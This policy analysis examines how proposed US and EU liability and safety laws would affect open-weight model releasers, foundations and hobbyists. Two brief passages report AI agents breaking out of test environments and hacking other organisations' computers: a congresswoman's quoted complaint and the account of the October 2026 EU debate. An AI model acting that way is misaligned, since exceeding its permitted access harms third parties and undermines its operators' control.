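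Durbin and Hawley present their bill as a help to small firms. According to its findings, unpredictable allocations of liability endanger small businesses, and a federal framework would give developers the certainty they need to innovate. The bill would provide less certainty than this suggests, because states could adopt stronger protections, and a releaser would have to follow each state's additions as well as the new federal rules.

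The Senate referred the bill to the Judiciary Committee the day it was introduced, and in late August 2026 the legislative tracker PolicyRisk still listed it as introduced. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

### The SAFE AI Act

Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November 2026. A discussion draft was out by early December. The bill is aimed at developers of the most capable models, known as frontier models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that it would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

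Jacob Robinson claims that the draft would end open-weight release because developers would be liable for versions that other people had fine-tuned. Suppose a stranger fine-tunes a released model and orders it to attack a hospital's computers. If the draft covers only actions that the model's operator did not intend, it applies to models that go wrong by themselves, and the developer is not liable for this attack because the stranger intended it. If the draft covers actions that the developer did not intend, the developer would be liable for nearly all misuse of the model by strangers.

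Robinson's claim also requires that the stranger's altered copy still count as the developer's model. The summary by Hashim and colleagues does not settle either point. The sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), does not mention open models. Robinson's reading is possible, but these accounts of the draft do not establish it.

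Even if he is right about fine-tuned versions, the draft would not end all open release, because it applies to frontier developers and most open models are well below the frontier. Small developers would suffer indirectly, by losing new frontier models to build on. That was also the complaint about SB 1047 that held up better.

Another part of the draft threatens open frontier models more directly, by letting the Commerce Secretary block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Secretary might well allow a company to offer a model through an API but forbid it to publish the weights. This would be regulation rather than liability. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to come into force, but the Secretary would have emergency powers to halt models almost immediately.

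### Bills about AI agents

When presenting the outline, Jacobs complained that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". The companies themselves, not strangers who had downloaded copies, were running those models. The same worry prompted two other proposals from the autumn of 2026, both about AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill that would make both the developers and the operators of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. For a hobbyist, prosecution may matter far more than damages, because someone with no savings can still be prosecuted.

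In the House, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October. The bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents harm them (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). It was still a draft in December.

Either proposal's effect on open release depends on who counts as an agent's developer. Someone who downloads a model and connects it to email, a web browser and a bank account has built an agent with weights that another group trained. If the law treats only the builder as the developer, the group that released the weights faces little risk of liability, and less than a company that runs agents on its own servers. If the law also treats that group as a developer, it can be held liable for harm done by an agent it never saw.

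### Proposals to limit liability

On 20 March 2026 the White House published a framework for federal AI legislation. It recommended that states not hold developers liable for "third parties' unlawful use of their models". Open releasers would probably gain the most from such a rule, since other people control every copy of their models. The rule resembles the protection that Congress gave gun makers in 2005. It would not cover accidents during lawful use, such as the student's model recommending a dangerous dose.

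Tran (2026) points out in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* that the boundary is unclear because the framework leaves states free to enforce consumer protection and child safety laws. If a company published a model without testing it and a criminal used it to shut down a hospital, the hospital would blame the careless release, while the company would call the attack a third party's unlawful use. Tran thinks courts can probably decide such cases under existing rules on defective design and foreseeable misuse. She expects a greater effect on state legislatures, which might avoid broad duties, such as continuing to monitor a model's use, for fear that developers would call them liability for users' conduct. Monitoring would be almost impossible for open releasers, so they would benefit from this caution.

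Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that by October the White House wanted lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, and that experts doubted that American law covered rogue agents. The two positions are compatible if the lawsuits concern what models do by themselves. Such lawsuits would do little for people harmed by criminals using downloaded weights.

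The March recommendation is still only a recommendation, and members of Congress have shown limited interest in it. Hashim and colleagues note that none of the three main federal bills on frontier AI would override stronger state laws. Even the Trump America AI Act, a Senate discussion draft from March 2026, would impose a duty on developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm, as Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) explains.

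Illinois's SB 3444 would give a narrower group much stronger protection. It covers disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause over $1 billion of property damage, including those in which a model helps someone build a biological or nuclear weapon. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that a frontier developer with a published safety plan would not be liable unless it caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. The bill has no means of enforcing the plan.

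The strange result is that a company could face an ordinary negligence claim if its carelessness injured 60 people, but not if it injured 600. A university group working below the frontier would get no protection, though its models are also less likely to cause a disaster of that size.

OpenAI, one of the companies the bill would protect, supported it as a way to reduce serious risks while still getting the technology to people and businesses. Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Weil told Munis that developers would get near-total protection in return for meeting a very weak requirement. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said that the law on highly dangerous activities does not usually require proof of intent or recklessness.

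Neither company's stated position was about open release. But the liability shield would be more useful to a frontier developer that publishes weights than to one that can cut off a dangerous customer.

Experts told Munis in April 2026 that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that Illinois had passed a new frontier model safety bill by June, but that does not mean SB 3444's liability shield became law. Anthropic had backed a rival bill, SB 3261, which would require safety plans and make developers liable for certain harms to children.

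### California's SB 1000

SB 1000 is about labelling and would not create liability for downstream harm. California already requires the makers of generative AI systems with over a million monthly users to embed a machine-readable mark in the images, video and audio those systems produce. SB 1000 would remove the user threshold. A student who posted a fine-tuned image model that Californians could download would then have the same duty as Google, with fines of $5,000 per violation per day. People who download the weights can remove the marking step, and it is unclear whether the draft's exception for what is not "technically feasible" would excuse the student.

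In August 2026, SB 1000 was awaiting a floor vote in the Assembly. The legislature had until 31 August to pass it, and the governor would have until 30 September to sign it. Whether or not it becomes law, from 1 January 2027 websites that host models for Californians to download must not knowingly offer systems that break the marking rule. SB 1000 would extend that ban to small developers' models, and cautious website operators might remove many of them.

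### Which proposals reach small releasers

| Proposal | Effect on small releasers | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Liable on the same terms as large companies | In Senate committee since September 2025 |
| SAFE AI Act | Aimed at frontier developers only | Discussion draft, December 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | Depends on who counts as an agent's developer | Discussion draft, October 2026 |
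| Hawley–Murphy bill | Depends on who counts as an agent's developer | Introduced, autumn 2026 |
| White House framework | Protected from state liability for others' unlawful use | Recommendation, March 2026 |
| Illinois SB 3444 | No protection, since only frontier developers qualify | Pending in April 2026 |
| California SB 1000 | Must mark images, video and audio | Awaiting an Assembly vote in August 2026 |

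AI LEAD is the only one of these bills that clearly exposes academics, hobbyists and small startups to damages for downstream harm. The usual form of the chilling-effect objection, which failed against SB 1047's final text, therefore has real force against AI LEAD. Congress could meet much of the objection by adding a cost threshold like SB 1047's, but people harmed by small models would then have to rely on existing law.

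## The EU's AI Act and liability directives

The European Union has considered three laws that matter to people who release open models, and people often confuse them in public debate. The AI Act gives developers duties, which regulators enforce with fines. The revised Product Liability Directive makes suppliers pay for harm caused by defective products, including software, even if they were careful. The AI Liability Directive would have made negligence easier to prove, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. Open-source groups' best-known warnings were about the AI Act, which does not provide compensation for victims.

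### What open-source groups asked for in 2023

Neither the Commission's draft of the AI Act nor the member states' 2022 version treated open-source AI as a separate category, according to *Concerns Over the Impact of the AI Act on Open-Source R&D* (2023), by the European think tank Open Future. Open Future expected the European Parliament to exempt open-source components but not foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other developers adapt.

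In April 2023, LAION, a German nonprofit that publishes datasets for training image models, sent *An Open Letter to the European Parliament*. The letter had the support of an association of more than 400 German AI companies and of Robin Rombach, who helped develop the image generator Stable Diffusion. The signatories wanted lawmakers to exempt open models, "where appropriate", from rules meant for closed services such as ChatGPT, and to match the requirements for foundation models to their risks. They also wanted public supercomputers for AI research. They argued that treating every foundation model as high-risk under the Act could make open ones "difficult or impossible" to develop in Europe and could entrench large proprietary firms.

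The letter's signatories made almost the whole chilling-effect objection without mentioning liability. They feared the cost of meeting requirements, and they named no model that anyone would have withheld. Open Future shared their worry about a chilling effect but conceded that regulating applications could not fully deal with the risks of foundation models, and that developers therefore had to address those risks during research and development.

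In July 2023, GitHub, Hugging Face, Creative Commons, EleutherAI, LAION and Open Future released a joint paper objecting that the draft AI Act would regulate upstream open-source projects as if they were commercial or finished products. CoinGeek quoted their warning that the Act "risks chilling" open-source AI. Creative Commons' *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* (2023) explains that the draft could have impeded people who only posted components in a public repository. The groups did not ask for a full exemption, and they acknowledged that open models can make harmful uses available to more people.

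### The exemption in the final Act

Lawmakers gave these groups part of what they wanted. The final Act, which took effect in stages from August 2024, has separate exemptions for AI systems, such as finished chatbots, and for the general-purpose models inside them.

The Act exempts free and open-source systems unless they are high-risk, fall under its prohibited practices, or must disclose to people that they are dealing with AI. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024), a law firm's guide, calls this exemption "surprisingly limited".

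The AI Act's exemption for open models frees developers from writing technical documentation for regulators and from giving information to companies that build on the model. To qualify, developers must use a licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model, and must publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use. They must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content because, according to Recital 104, publishing weights reveals little about the data behind them.

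A developer loses the exemption if the model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk once training takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 1047's threshold. A new model trained with as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B would therefore be presumed to pose systemic risk, though SB 1047 would not have covered it. Its developer would have to test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents, even after publishing the weights.

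A university group below that threshold would have some paperwork to do, and its lawyer could predict most of the cost. That is a much smaller burden than LAION had feared. It is harder to tell whether the group's licence qualifies.

The Act does not list acceptable licences, but users must be able to "freely access, use, modify and redistribute" the model, according to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 102*. The licence may require them to credit the developer and to share their own versions on similar terms. But many open-weight models have licences that forbid certain uses. BLOOM, one of the projects Engler had wanted to protect, has such a licence and, on a strict reading, would not qualify. A releaser who uses the licence to discourage misuse could therefore have more duties than one who doesn't.

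In *Maybe Meta’s Llama claims to be open source because of the EU*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought it credible that Meta calls Llama "open source" partly to benefit from the Act, even though Llama's licence fails the usual definition. But he added that Meta had reportedly stretched the term long before the Act existed. Kazeeva (2026), in *Perspectives for Open Source AI*, argues that the Act's imprecise definition rewards "openish" systems. She concludes that the Act discourages people from contributing to open-source projects based in Europe. Her legal analysis can show that the Act's open-source exemption is narrow and vague, but not how many people it has discouraged.

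Nobody could be fined under these rules for models before 2 August 2026. The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on that date, as Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute explained to Jahangir (2026) in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. Under the Product Liability Directive, a breach of safety rules can also help a victim show that a product was defective, so the Act may indirectly affect damages.

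### Strict liability for software

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect.

Most victims would be unable to prove a defect inside a neural network, so the directive eases their burden of proof. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025), in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, describe several presumptions. If a product obviously malfunctions in foreseeable use, a court may presume that it is defective. If proof is still excessively difficult for technical reasons after the supplier has disclosed its evidence, the victim need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely.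 The supplier can then try to prove otherwise.

The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable under the directive for injuries the agent causes, but not for purely financial losses. Only individuals can claim, and they cannot claim for property they use solely for work. A family could sue over a fatal dose recommended by a medical model, but a power company could not use the directive to recover the cost of a wrecked grid, so the directive is much less relevant than SB 1047 to attacks on infrastructure.

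The directive also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. heise online's *Update for liability law*, a report on the German bill that implements the directive, says the exclusion is meant to keep "incalculable liability risks" from stifling innovation in the community. Lawmakers here accepted the chilling-effect objection and wrote it into liability law. According to heise, they were as concerned about uncertainty over the size of the risk as about the damages themselves.

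### A university and a startup

If the university group posts its model on Hugging Face under a free licence and charges nobody, the group will normally be outside the directive. If a company then builds the model into drug-dosing software, and a defect in the model leads the software to recommend a fatal dose, the company is liable for the defect, not the university. For this reason, PwC's *Einführung der Produkthaftung für Software*, a guide to the German bill, warns manufacturers to take particular care with open-source software.

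This arrangement puts the cost on a business that can test the model for its own purpose and recover the expense from its customers. But it may also lead businesses to prefer models from commercial suppliers, much as they might under AI LEAD, even if universities keep publishing. When a company buys a defective component from a commercial supplier, both are liable, as BVMed's *Reform des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) explains to German makers of medical devices, but if the component is a university's free model, the company alone is strictly liable.

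The university's lawyer would still have two worries. The exclusion covers only strict liability, so a victim could sue the university for negligence under national law. The directive also describes free software as software whose source code is openly shared, and a group that publishes weights but keeps its training code private can't be sure that a court would agree it has shared the source.

A startup that gives its model away and sells support is in a weaker position. Under the directive, supplying something free of charge can still be a commercial activity. The recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) give payment and the collection of personal data as signs of commercial activity. They do not mention paid support, although the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on software security, does. A court could reasonably decide that the free download attracts customers for the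 support and is therefore commercial. The AI Act is stricter, since one of its recitals treats paid technical support as a way of making money from a model, which rules out the open-source exemption. The startup could reply that recitals guide interpretation but are not binding, and that its support is optional.

If the directive applies, the startup cannot avoid liability to an injured person through its licence. If its expected damages were $50,000, the same as the careful university group's under strict liability, it could recover them by charging each of its 40 support customers $1,250 more. That may be affordable, but the customers would be paying for accidents among perhaps thousands of people who download the model for free.

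The startup also remains responsible for new flaws while it controls the product, and being able to supply updates counts as control. If it stops fixing security holes, it may be liable for the resulting harm. It is not responsible for harm caused by a user ignoring an update.

If the dosing company uses the startup's model and has to compensate a patient, it may try to recover the money from the startup. The directive bars this if the supplier is a small software firm and the contract waived the claim. Freeman and colleagues report that the German and Slovak bills omit this provision. The German government considers the provision unnecessary because firms can already agree to such waivers under contract law.

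### National laws in 2026

The directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The original text gave the date as 9 December, and the EU later corrected it. Unlike AI LEAD, the directive leaves models already on the market by then under the old rules.

Each member state has to pass its own law by 9 December. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so by August. Twelve more had drafts, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands expecting to adopt theirs in the autumn. Seven, including France, had taken only initial steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. If a state misses the deadline, victims generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company and must use the older national law.

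National laws will also differ. Most of the published drafts let a supplier avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific knowledge at the time, but Finland does not plan to offer this defence. It could matter a great deal for AI models, because developers often fail to foresee what their models can do. Finland and Sweden may also make the presumptions easier to use, though Reed Smith doubts that the directive permits this. A startup that posts weights for all of Europe to download therefore cannot work out its liability from the directive alone.

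### Why the Commission withdrew the AI Liability Directive

The AI Liability Directive would have mattered more to universities and hobbyists, because it concerned negligence claims, which the exclusion for free software does not block. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* describes the directive's two main measures. Courts could have ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems suspected of causing harm, and could have presumed a causal link in a victim's favour unless the defendant rebutted it. For example, a victim who proved that a developer had skipped a legally required safety test might not have had to prove exactly how that omission led to the harmful output.

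Kai Zenner, an aide to Axel Voss, the German conservative steering the proposal through Parliament, argued in Simmons & Simmons' *AI Liability Directive* that the proposal created no new legal obligations for developers. This was a good reply to complaints about red tape, but the chilling-effect objection is about exposure to liability, which easier proof increases even if developers' duties stay the same. If three in ten victims of careless releases could prove their case instead of one in ten, careless developers' expected damages would triple. Developers who had taken reasonable care would still owe nothing, though they might spend more defending themselves.

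The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal and did so on 6 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*. The Commission said it foresaw no agreement, and Jozef Síkela, a commissioner, later blamed "a big reluctance by the Council". The withdrawal was also part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. The proposal's supporters in Parliament blamed pressure from the technology industry, according to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*, and Voss warned of a "Wild West".

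None of the reasons the Commission gave concerned open models. The closest argument came from Kosma Złotowski, a Polish conservative who drafted an opinion for Parliament's internal market committee. BABL AI's *European Parliament Committee Opposes AI Liability Directive, Citing Innovation Risks* reports that the draft called the directive "premature and unnecessary" and cited the risk of litigation and the burden on small firms. The committee backed the opinion by 32 votes to 15 in May 2025, three months after the Commission announced the withdrawal, so the vote cannot have prompted it. Worries about innovation probably contributed to the withdrawal, but there is little sign that concern about academic or volunteer releases did.

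### The calls for new rules in October 2026

Voss and Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who had helped negotiate the AI Act, asked the Commission in 2025 to revive the directive in updated form. A Parliament study that July went further and recommended strict liability for high-risk AI systems. The demand returned in October 2026, after AI agents run by OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' computers.

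Benifei argued that fines under the AI Act punish companies without compensating victims, who still struggle to prove fault and causation when an AI system acts on its own. This criticism is fair. The Product Liability Directive makes it easier for injured individuals to prove their claims, but it would not help a business whose systems an AI agent had hacked.

Parliament debated the matter on 22 October. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and urged the Commission to bring the directive back. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a liability act that also covered the development and testing of AI. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, replied that the AI Act already gave Europe a full rulebook. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home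 and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that Síkela defended the withdrawal, pointing to the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive.

In Soares's account of the debate, nobody mentioned open-weight models. A rule about testing would mostly affect companies that run powerful agents on their own computers. A broader act could also expose universities and hobbyists, unless it copied the Product Liability Directive's exclusion. Van Sparrentak compared AI companies to the maker of a phone charger that explodes in somebody's house, a comparison that fits a startup with paying customers better than a university that gives its model away.

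## The EU Cyber Resilience Act and free software

Developers of free software made the chilling-effect objection to another European law, the Cyber Resilience Act, and some made it more specifically than the AI groups had. Free software, also called open-source software, is software whose source code anyone can read, use, change and pass on. The Act sets security standards for software and connected devices, and regulators enforce it with fines. The Act does not compensate victims, but some critics feared lawsuits as well. One critic warned that it might have to stop supplying its software to Europeans.

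### What the September 2022 proposal required

The European Commission adopted its proposal for the Act on 15 September 2022. It covered almost any hardware or software that people could be expected to connect to a device or network. The Commission had considered regulating only physical devices and their built-in software, but chose the broader option, which it estimated would reduce companies' costs from security incidents by €180 billion to €290 billion a year.

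The proposal, as published by the Council of the European Union, required manufacturers to assess a product's security risks before release, design it accordingly and check any components taken from others. They then had to write technical documentation, confirm that the product met the requirements and attach the CE mark, which declares that a product meets EU rules. After release, they had to fix vulnerabilities for the product's expected lifetime or five years, whichever was shorter. The riskiest products also needed an outside assessment. Fines could reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover.

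A "manufacturer" could be anyone who developed software and marketed it under their own name, even for free. Volunteers therefore depended on recital 10, which exempted free software "developed or supplied outside the course of a commercial activity". The proposal did not define "commercial activity". According to the recital, the term might cover charging for technical support, running a platform that the manufacturer used to make money from other services, and some uses of personal data. The word "might" suggested that other activities could count too.

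### How a volunteer could become a manufacturer

Suppose a volunteer maintains a free program for reading image files. Users donate €4,000 a year, and a camera company pays €2,000 a year for technical support. The support contract is the clearest problem, because the recital named paid support as a possible sign of commercial activity. If the contract counted as commercial activity, the volunteer would have had a manufacturer's duties for a program that nearly everyone used without paying.

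The recital did not mention donations. Lawyers could have argued either that donations were gifts or that regular income from users made the project a small business. Grants and sponsorship raised the same question. The digital rights group EFF pointed out that free software depends on such income and considered the recital's idea of commercial activity much too broad.

Paid staff made it harder to distinguish commercial from noncommercial activity. Mike Linksvayer, GitHub's policy director, noted that developers work on free software with and without pay, including at companies, governments, universities and nonprofits. If the camera company let an employee spend Fridays improving the volunteer's program, the company's motive would be commercial even though the program remained free. The draft did not specify whether that would affect the volunteer.

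The volunteer might have refused the money and kept publishing the program. If compliance cost €5,000 a year, giving up a €2,000 support contract would have been cheaper than complying. Aertsen, a technologist at the Dutch software developer NLnet Labs, warned of this kind of barrier for projects moving from volunteer work to earning some income. The effect would not show up in a count of withdrawn programs, though the software might be less secure because nobody could afford to maintain it properly.

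### The predictions

The Python Software Foundation (2023), an American nonprofit, supports the Python programming language, distributes it free of charge and runs PyPI, a public library from which people were downloading 10 billion software packages in an average month. On 11 April 2023, it warned that it could become financially liable for any product containing Python code, though it earned nothing from those products. The potential costs, it wrote, would make it "impossible in practice" to keep providing Python and PyPI to the European public.

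This was a more useful prediction than those in the open letters about AI, because the foundation named itself as the supplier that would withdraw. Its reason also applied to its own finances. Organisations like it may sell conference tickets or classes, and it worried that regulators would treat these as the "other services" in recital 10. But the warning was also part of a campaign asking readers to write to members of the European Parliament before the deadline for amendments later that month, so the foundation had reason to stress the worst reading of the draft.

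The foundation discussed the proposed Cyber Resilience Act and the proposed product liability rules together, but only the liability rules would have made suppliers compensate injured people. Its fear of "ruinously costly legal action" therefore fits those rules better, while the risk from the Act was compliance work and fines.

The same month, the Eclipse Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, and eleven other organisations sent the Commission an open letter. Eclipse Foundation's *Open Source and the Cyber Resilience Act* calls the law an "unnecessary economic and technological risk". TechCrunch's *In letter to EU, open source bodies say Cyber Resilience Act could have ‘chilling effect’* quotes the signatories' prediction that the law would have a chilling effect on free software worldwide. The signatories, who included Linux Foundation Europe, also complained that lawmakers were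 about to regulate more than 70% of the software in Europe without consulting its developers in any depth.

Others had already objected through the Commission's consultation. The Open Source Initiative's *The ultimate list of reactions to the Cyber Resilience Act* counts 131 responses, of which 18 shared the organisation's concerns to some degree. Sonatype, which maintains free public repositories and sells related services, described an "unenviable choice" between expensive compliance and closing the repositories, completely or only to Europeans. The Linux Foundation's security group, OpenSSF, asked lawmakers to replace "commercial activity" with "paid or monetised product", saying the existing term caused "enormous confusion".

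GitHub objected to the draft's requirement that products have no known exploitable vulnerabilities, because manufacturers regularly learn of new ones and have to decide which to fix first. A better exemption for free software would not have solved this problem for companies. The enacted Act kept a version of the requirement.

### Was the draft already clear?

Some readers thought the foundations had misread the proposal. One commenter on the Python warning's coverage in LWN, a news site for Linux developers, believed that European law already defined commercial activity. Another, pbonzini (2023), in *The Python Software Foundation on European cybersecurity*, found the wording "pretty clear". On this reading, the law did not cover nonprofit projects, and its rule about people who modified a product applied only to changes made after a manufacturer had put it on the market, not to volunteers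 improving Python itself.

Ciarán O'Riordan of OpenForum Europe, which was lobbying lawmakers on the issue, replied that "manufacturer" was a legal term that could include software developers. Under the Commission's Blue Guide, a handbook on EU product rules, supplying something for free could also be commercial. O'Riordan added that companies built on free software needed protection too, and that even a little compliance work might deter people from contributing.

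O'Riordan had the better argument about the text. The draft exempted software supplied outside a commercial activity, but it did not exempt nonprofits as such, and a nonprofit can sell technical support. But pbonzini was probably right that the Commission did not intend to make hobbyists responsible for routers and password managers containing their code. When pressed, pbonzini accepted that another critic, the Internet Systems Consortium, had made a reasonable request for a more precise definition. By then the two sides disagreed mainly about how far developers should trust regulators to interpret an unclear law sensibly.

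### The enacted definition of commercial activity

Parliament and the Council reached an informal agreement on 30 November 2023, and the Act became law in late 2024. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024) deals with most of the activities that had worried the foundations.

| Activity | Recital 10 of the 2022 draft | Enacted recitals |
|---|---|---|
| Donations | Not mentioned | Not commercial if the project does not intend to make a profit |
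| Grants and sponsorship | Not mentioned | How a project pays for development does not matter |
| Paid support | A possible sign of commercial activity | A possible sign, unless the price only recovers costs |
| Code written by companies' employees | Not mentioned | Does not by itself make a project commercial |
| A nonprofit's other earnings | Unclear | Development is not commercial if all earnings after costs serve nonprofit aims |
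| Hosting other people's software | Unclear if the host sold other services | Hosting alone does not count |

The Act also does not apply to people who contribute code to free software projects they are not responsible for. The Python Software Foundation had criticised the draft's rule that anyone who substantially modified a product became a manufacturer. Under the final text, a modifier becomes one only if they also supply the modified product on the market.

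The changes make the volunteer with the image program much less likely to have a manufacturer's duties. The donations and the employee's work on Fridays do not make the project commercial. The €2,000 support contract still might, if it brings in more than the support costs to provide. The recital leaves open whether the volunteer's own evening work counts as a cost. A company that gives its software away and sells support at a profit gets little help from the changes and may still have all of a manufacturer's duties.

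Most of the new wording is in the non-binding recitals. The enacted text still does not formally define "commercial activity", so lawmakers reduced the uncertainty mainly by adding examples.

The volunteer's customers take on some of the work instead. If the camera company builds the program into its cameras, it must check that the program is secure, for example by reviewing the update history or running tests. If it finds a flaw, it must tell the volunteer, deal with the flaw and, where appropriate, share the fix. The Python Software Foundation had asked lawmakers to "follow the money", and this arrangement largely does so.

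### Open-source software stewards

Lawmakers also created a new legal category for foundations, the open-source software steward. A steward is an organisation, other than a manufacturer, that provides lasting support for particular free software intended for commercial use and keeps that software viable. Individuals cannot be stewards. A foundation that hosts and manages a program used in commercial products would probably be a steward, even if it never sells the program.

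A steward must write a cybersecurity policy, encourage developers to handle vulnerabilities well, and cooperate with regulators who ask for help. If it takes part in developing the software, it must report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. It must also report severe security incidents affecting the computer systems it provides to developers. But it does not have to certify the software and may not attach the CE mark to it.

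According to one of its recitals, the Act was supposed to exempt stewards from all fines. But its article on penalties originally exempted them only from the fines in its third to ninth paragraphs. The largest fines, up to €15 million or 2.5% of turnover, were in the second paragraph, which covered breaches of reporting rules that partly apply to stewards. Read literally, the Act left stewards exposed to these fines. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2025) extended the exemption to the second paragraph in July 2025.

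The Act exempts stewards from fines but not from civil liability. A person harmed by badly maintained free software could still bring a negligence claim against a foundation under national law and try to use the foundation's own security policy as evidence of what it should have done. The Act states only that reporting a vulnerability or incident does not in itself increase the liability of whoever reports it. The new Product Liability Directive separately excludes non-commercial free software, so most foundations should also avoid strict liability.

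A business that sells free software can face lawsuits as well as fines. The Act requires manufacturers to provide security updates, and failing to provide them can make a company liable under the directive. From 11 December 2027, consumer groups will also be able to bring collective actions over breaches of the Act that harm consumers.

A university group that posts a model for free would normally be outside the Act. Even a group that sold its model could argue that the weights are not covered, because the Act defines software as computer code and weights are numbers that code uses. A company selling a complete AI program would find that argument much harder to make.

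### How the foundations responded

The critics largely welcomed the final text. In December 2023, Aertsen added a note to *Open-source software vs. the proposed Cyber Resilience Act* saying that lawmakers had heard the concerns and were addressing them. The Python Software Foundation, in *EU’s Cyber Resilience Act Passes with Wins for Open Source* (2024), praised the clearer account of commercial activity and credited OpenForum Europe with bringing the community's concerns to legislators. It planned to keep watching how regulators used the idea of a steward, which was new to European law.

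The foundation's forecast about leaving Europe was never tested, because it concerned the 2022 draft, which did not become law. The foundation's reaction to the final text suggests that it had objected to particular wording rather than to security rules as such. That reaction does not show whether the foundation would have cut off European users, or whether regulators would have pursued it if it had stayed.

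Other organisations prepared to comply. TechRadar's *Open source foundations unite on common standards for EU's Cyber Resilience Act* reports that seven foundations joined to write shared standards. The Linux Foundation's *Step 3* now explains how projects should notify European authorities about exploited vulnerabilities and serious incidents. These efforts are a good sign that large foundations intend to stay, but weaker evidence about individual maintainers, who have no compliance staff and can abandon a project without announcing why.

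### Guidance and the first reporting duties

Developers waited more than a year and a half after the Act became law for the Commission's final guidance. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the Commission published answers to common questions in December 2025 and draft guidance on 3 March 2026, then adopted the final guidance on 27 July. Linklaters' *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) noted in March that companies preparing for the Act had found several grey areas, including its treatment of open-source projects. These grey areas remained even though the Act had become law with a better exemption than the one the foundations had first criticised.

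Open Source For You's *EU Clarifies CRA Rules For Non Commercial Open Source* reports that the Commission's final guidance confirms that freely available software is generally outside the Act unless somebody supplies it commercially. An industry coalition had complained that the draft guidance defined free software too narrowly. Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* says the Commission responded by accepting that common ways of sharing code can meet the definition.

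The guidance is not legally binding, so a court could still disagree with it. It also helps only people who know about it. A hobbyist who has heard of €15 million fines but not of the exemption might stop publishing software that the Act does not cover. That would be a chilling effect in the strict sense, and better publicity would do more to prevent it than amending the Act again.

The first major duties began on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns of an exploited vulnerability must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. These duties also cover products already on sale. Authorities cannot fine the smallest firms for missing the 24-hour deadline.

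September's start date concerned manufacturers, so it is a poor test of the foundations' predictions. *Art. 24 CRA*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's annotated copy of the article on stewards, gives 11 December 2027 as the start date for stewards' duties. Manufacturers' design, documentation and certification duties start on the same day. Any developer who would leave Europe to avoid that work could reasonably wait until late 2027 to decide.

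### California's age-attestation law

A 2025 California law provoked similar protests from free-software developers, and the legislature amended it in 2026. The law requires operating systems to ask for the user's age during account setup and to tell apps the user's age group. This is awkward for volunteers who give away an operating system and keep no user accounts themselves. The state's Attorney General enforces the law through civil penalties, so if a project barred Californians because of it, that would be evidence of how volunteers respond to regulation, but not of how they respond to the threat of paying damages to victims.

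## What developers of open models have done

Some developers offer a model in one country and withhold it from another. These cases are the most useful evidence about how law affects releases, because the model and its training cost are the same in both places. Meta and the Chinese company Tencent have excluded the European Union from some of their open-weight models, though probably not because of liability.

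### Meta's European exclusion

In July 2024 Meta announced that it would keep its forthcoming multimodal Llama model out of the EU, and blamed the "unpredictable nature" of regulation there. Lofgren cited this decision against SB 1047 a few weeks later.

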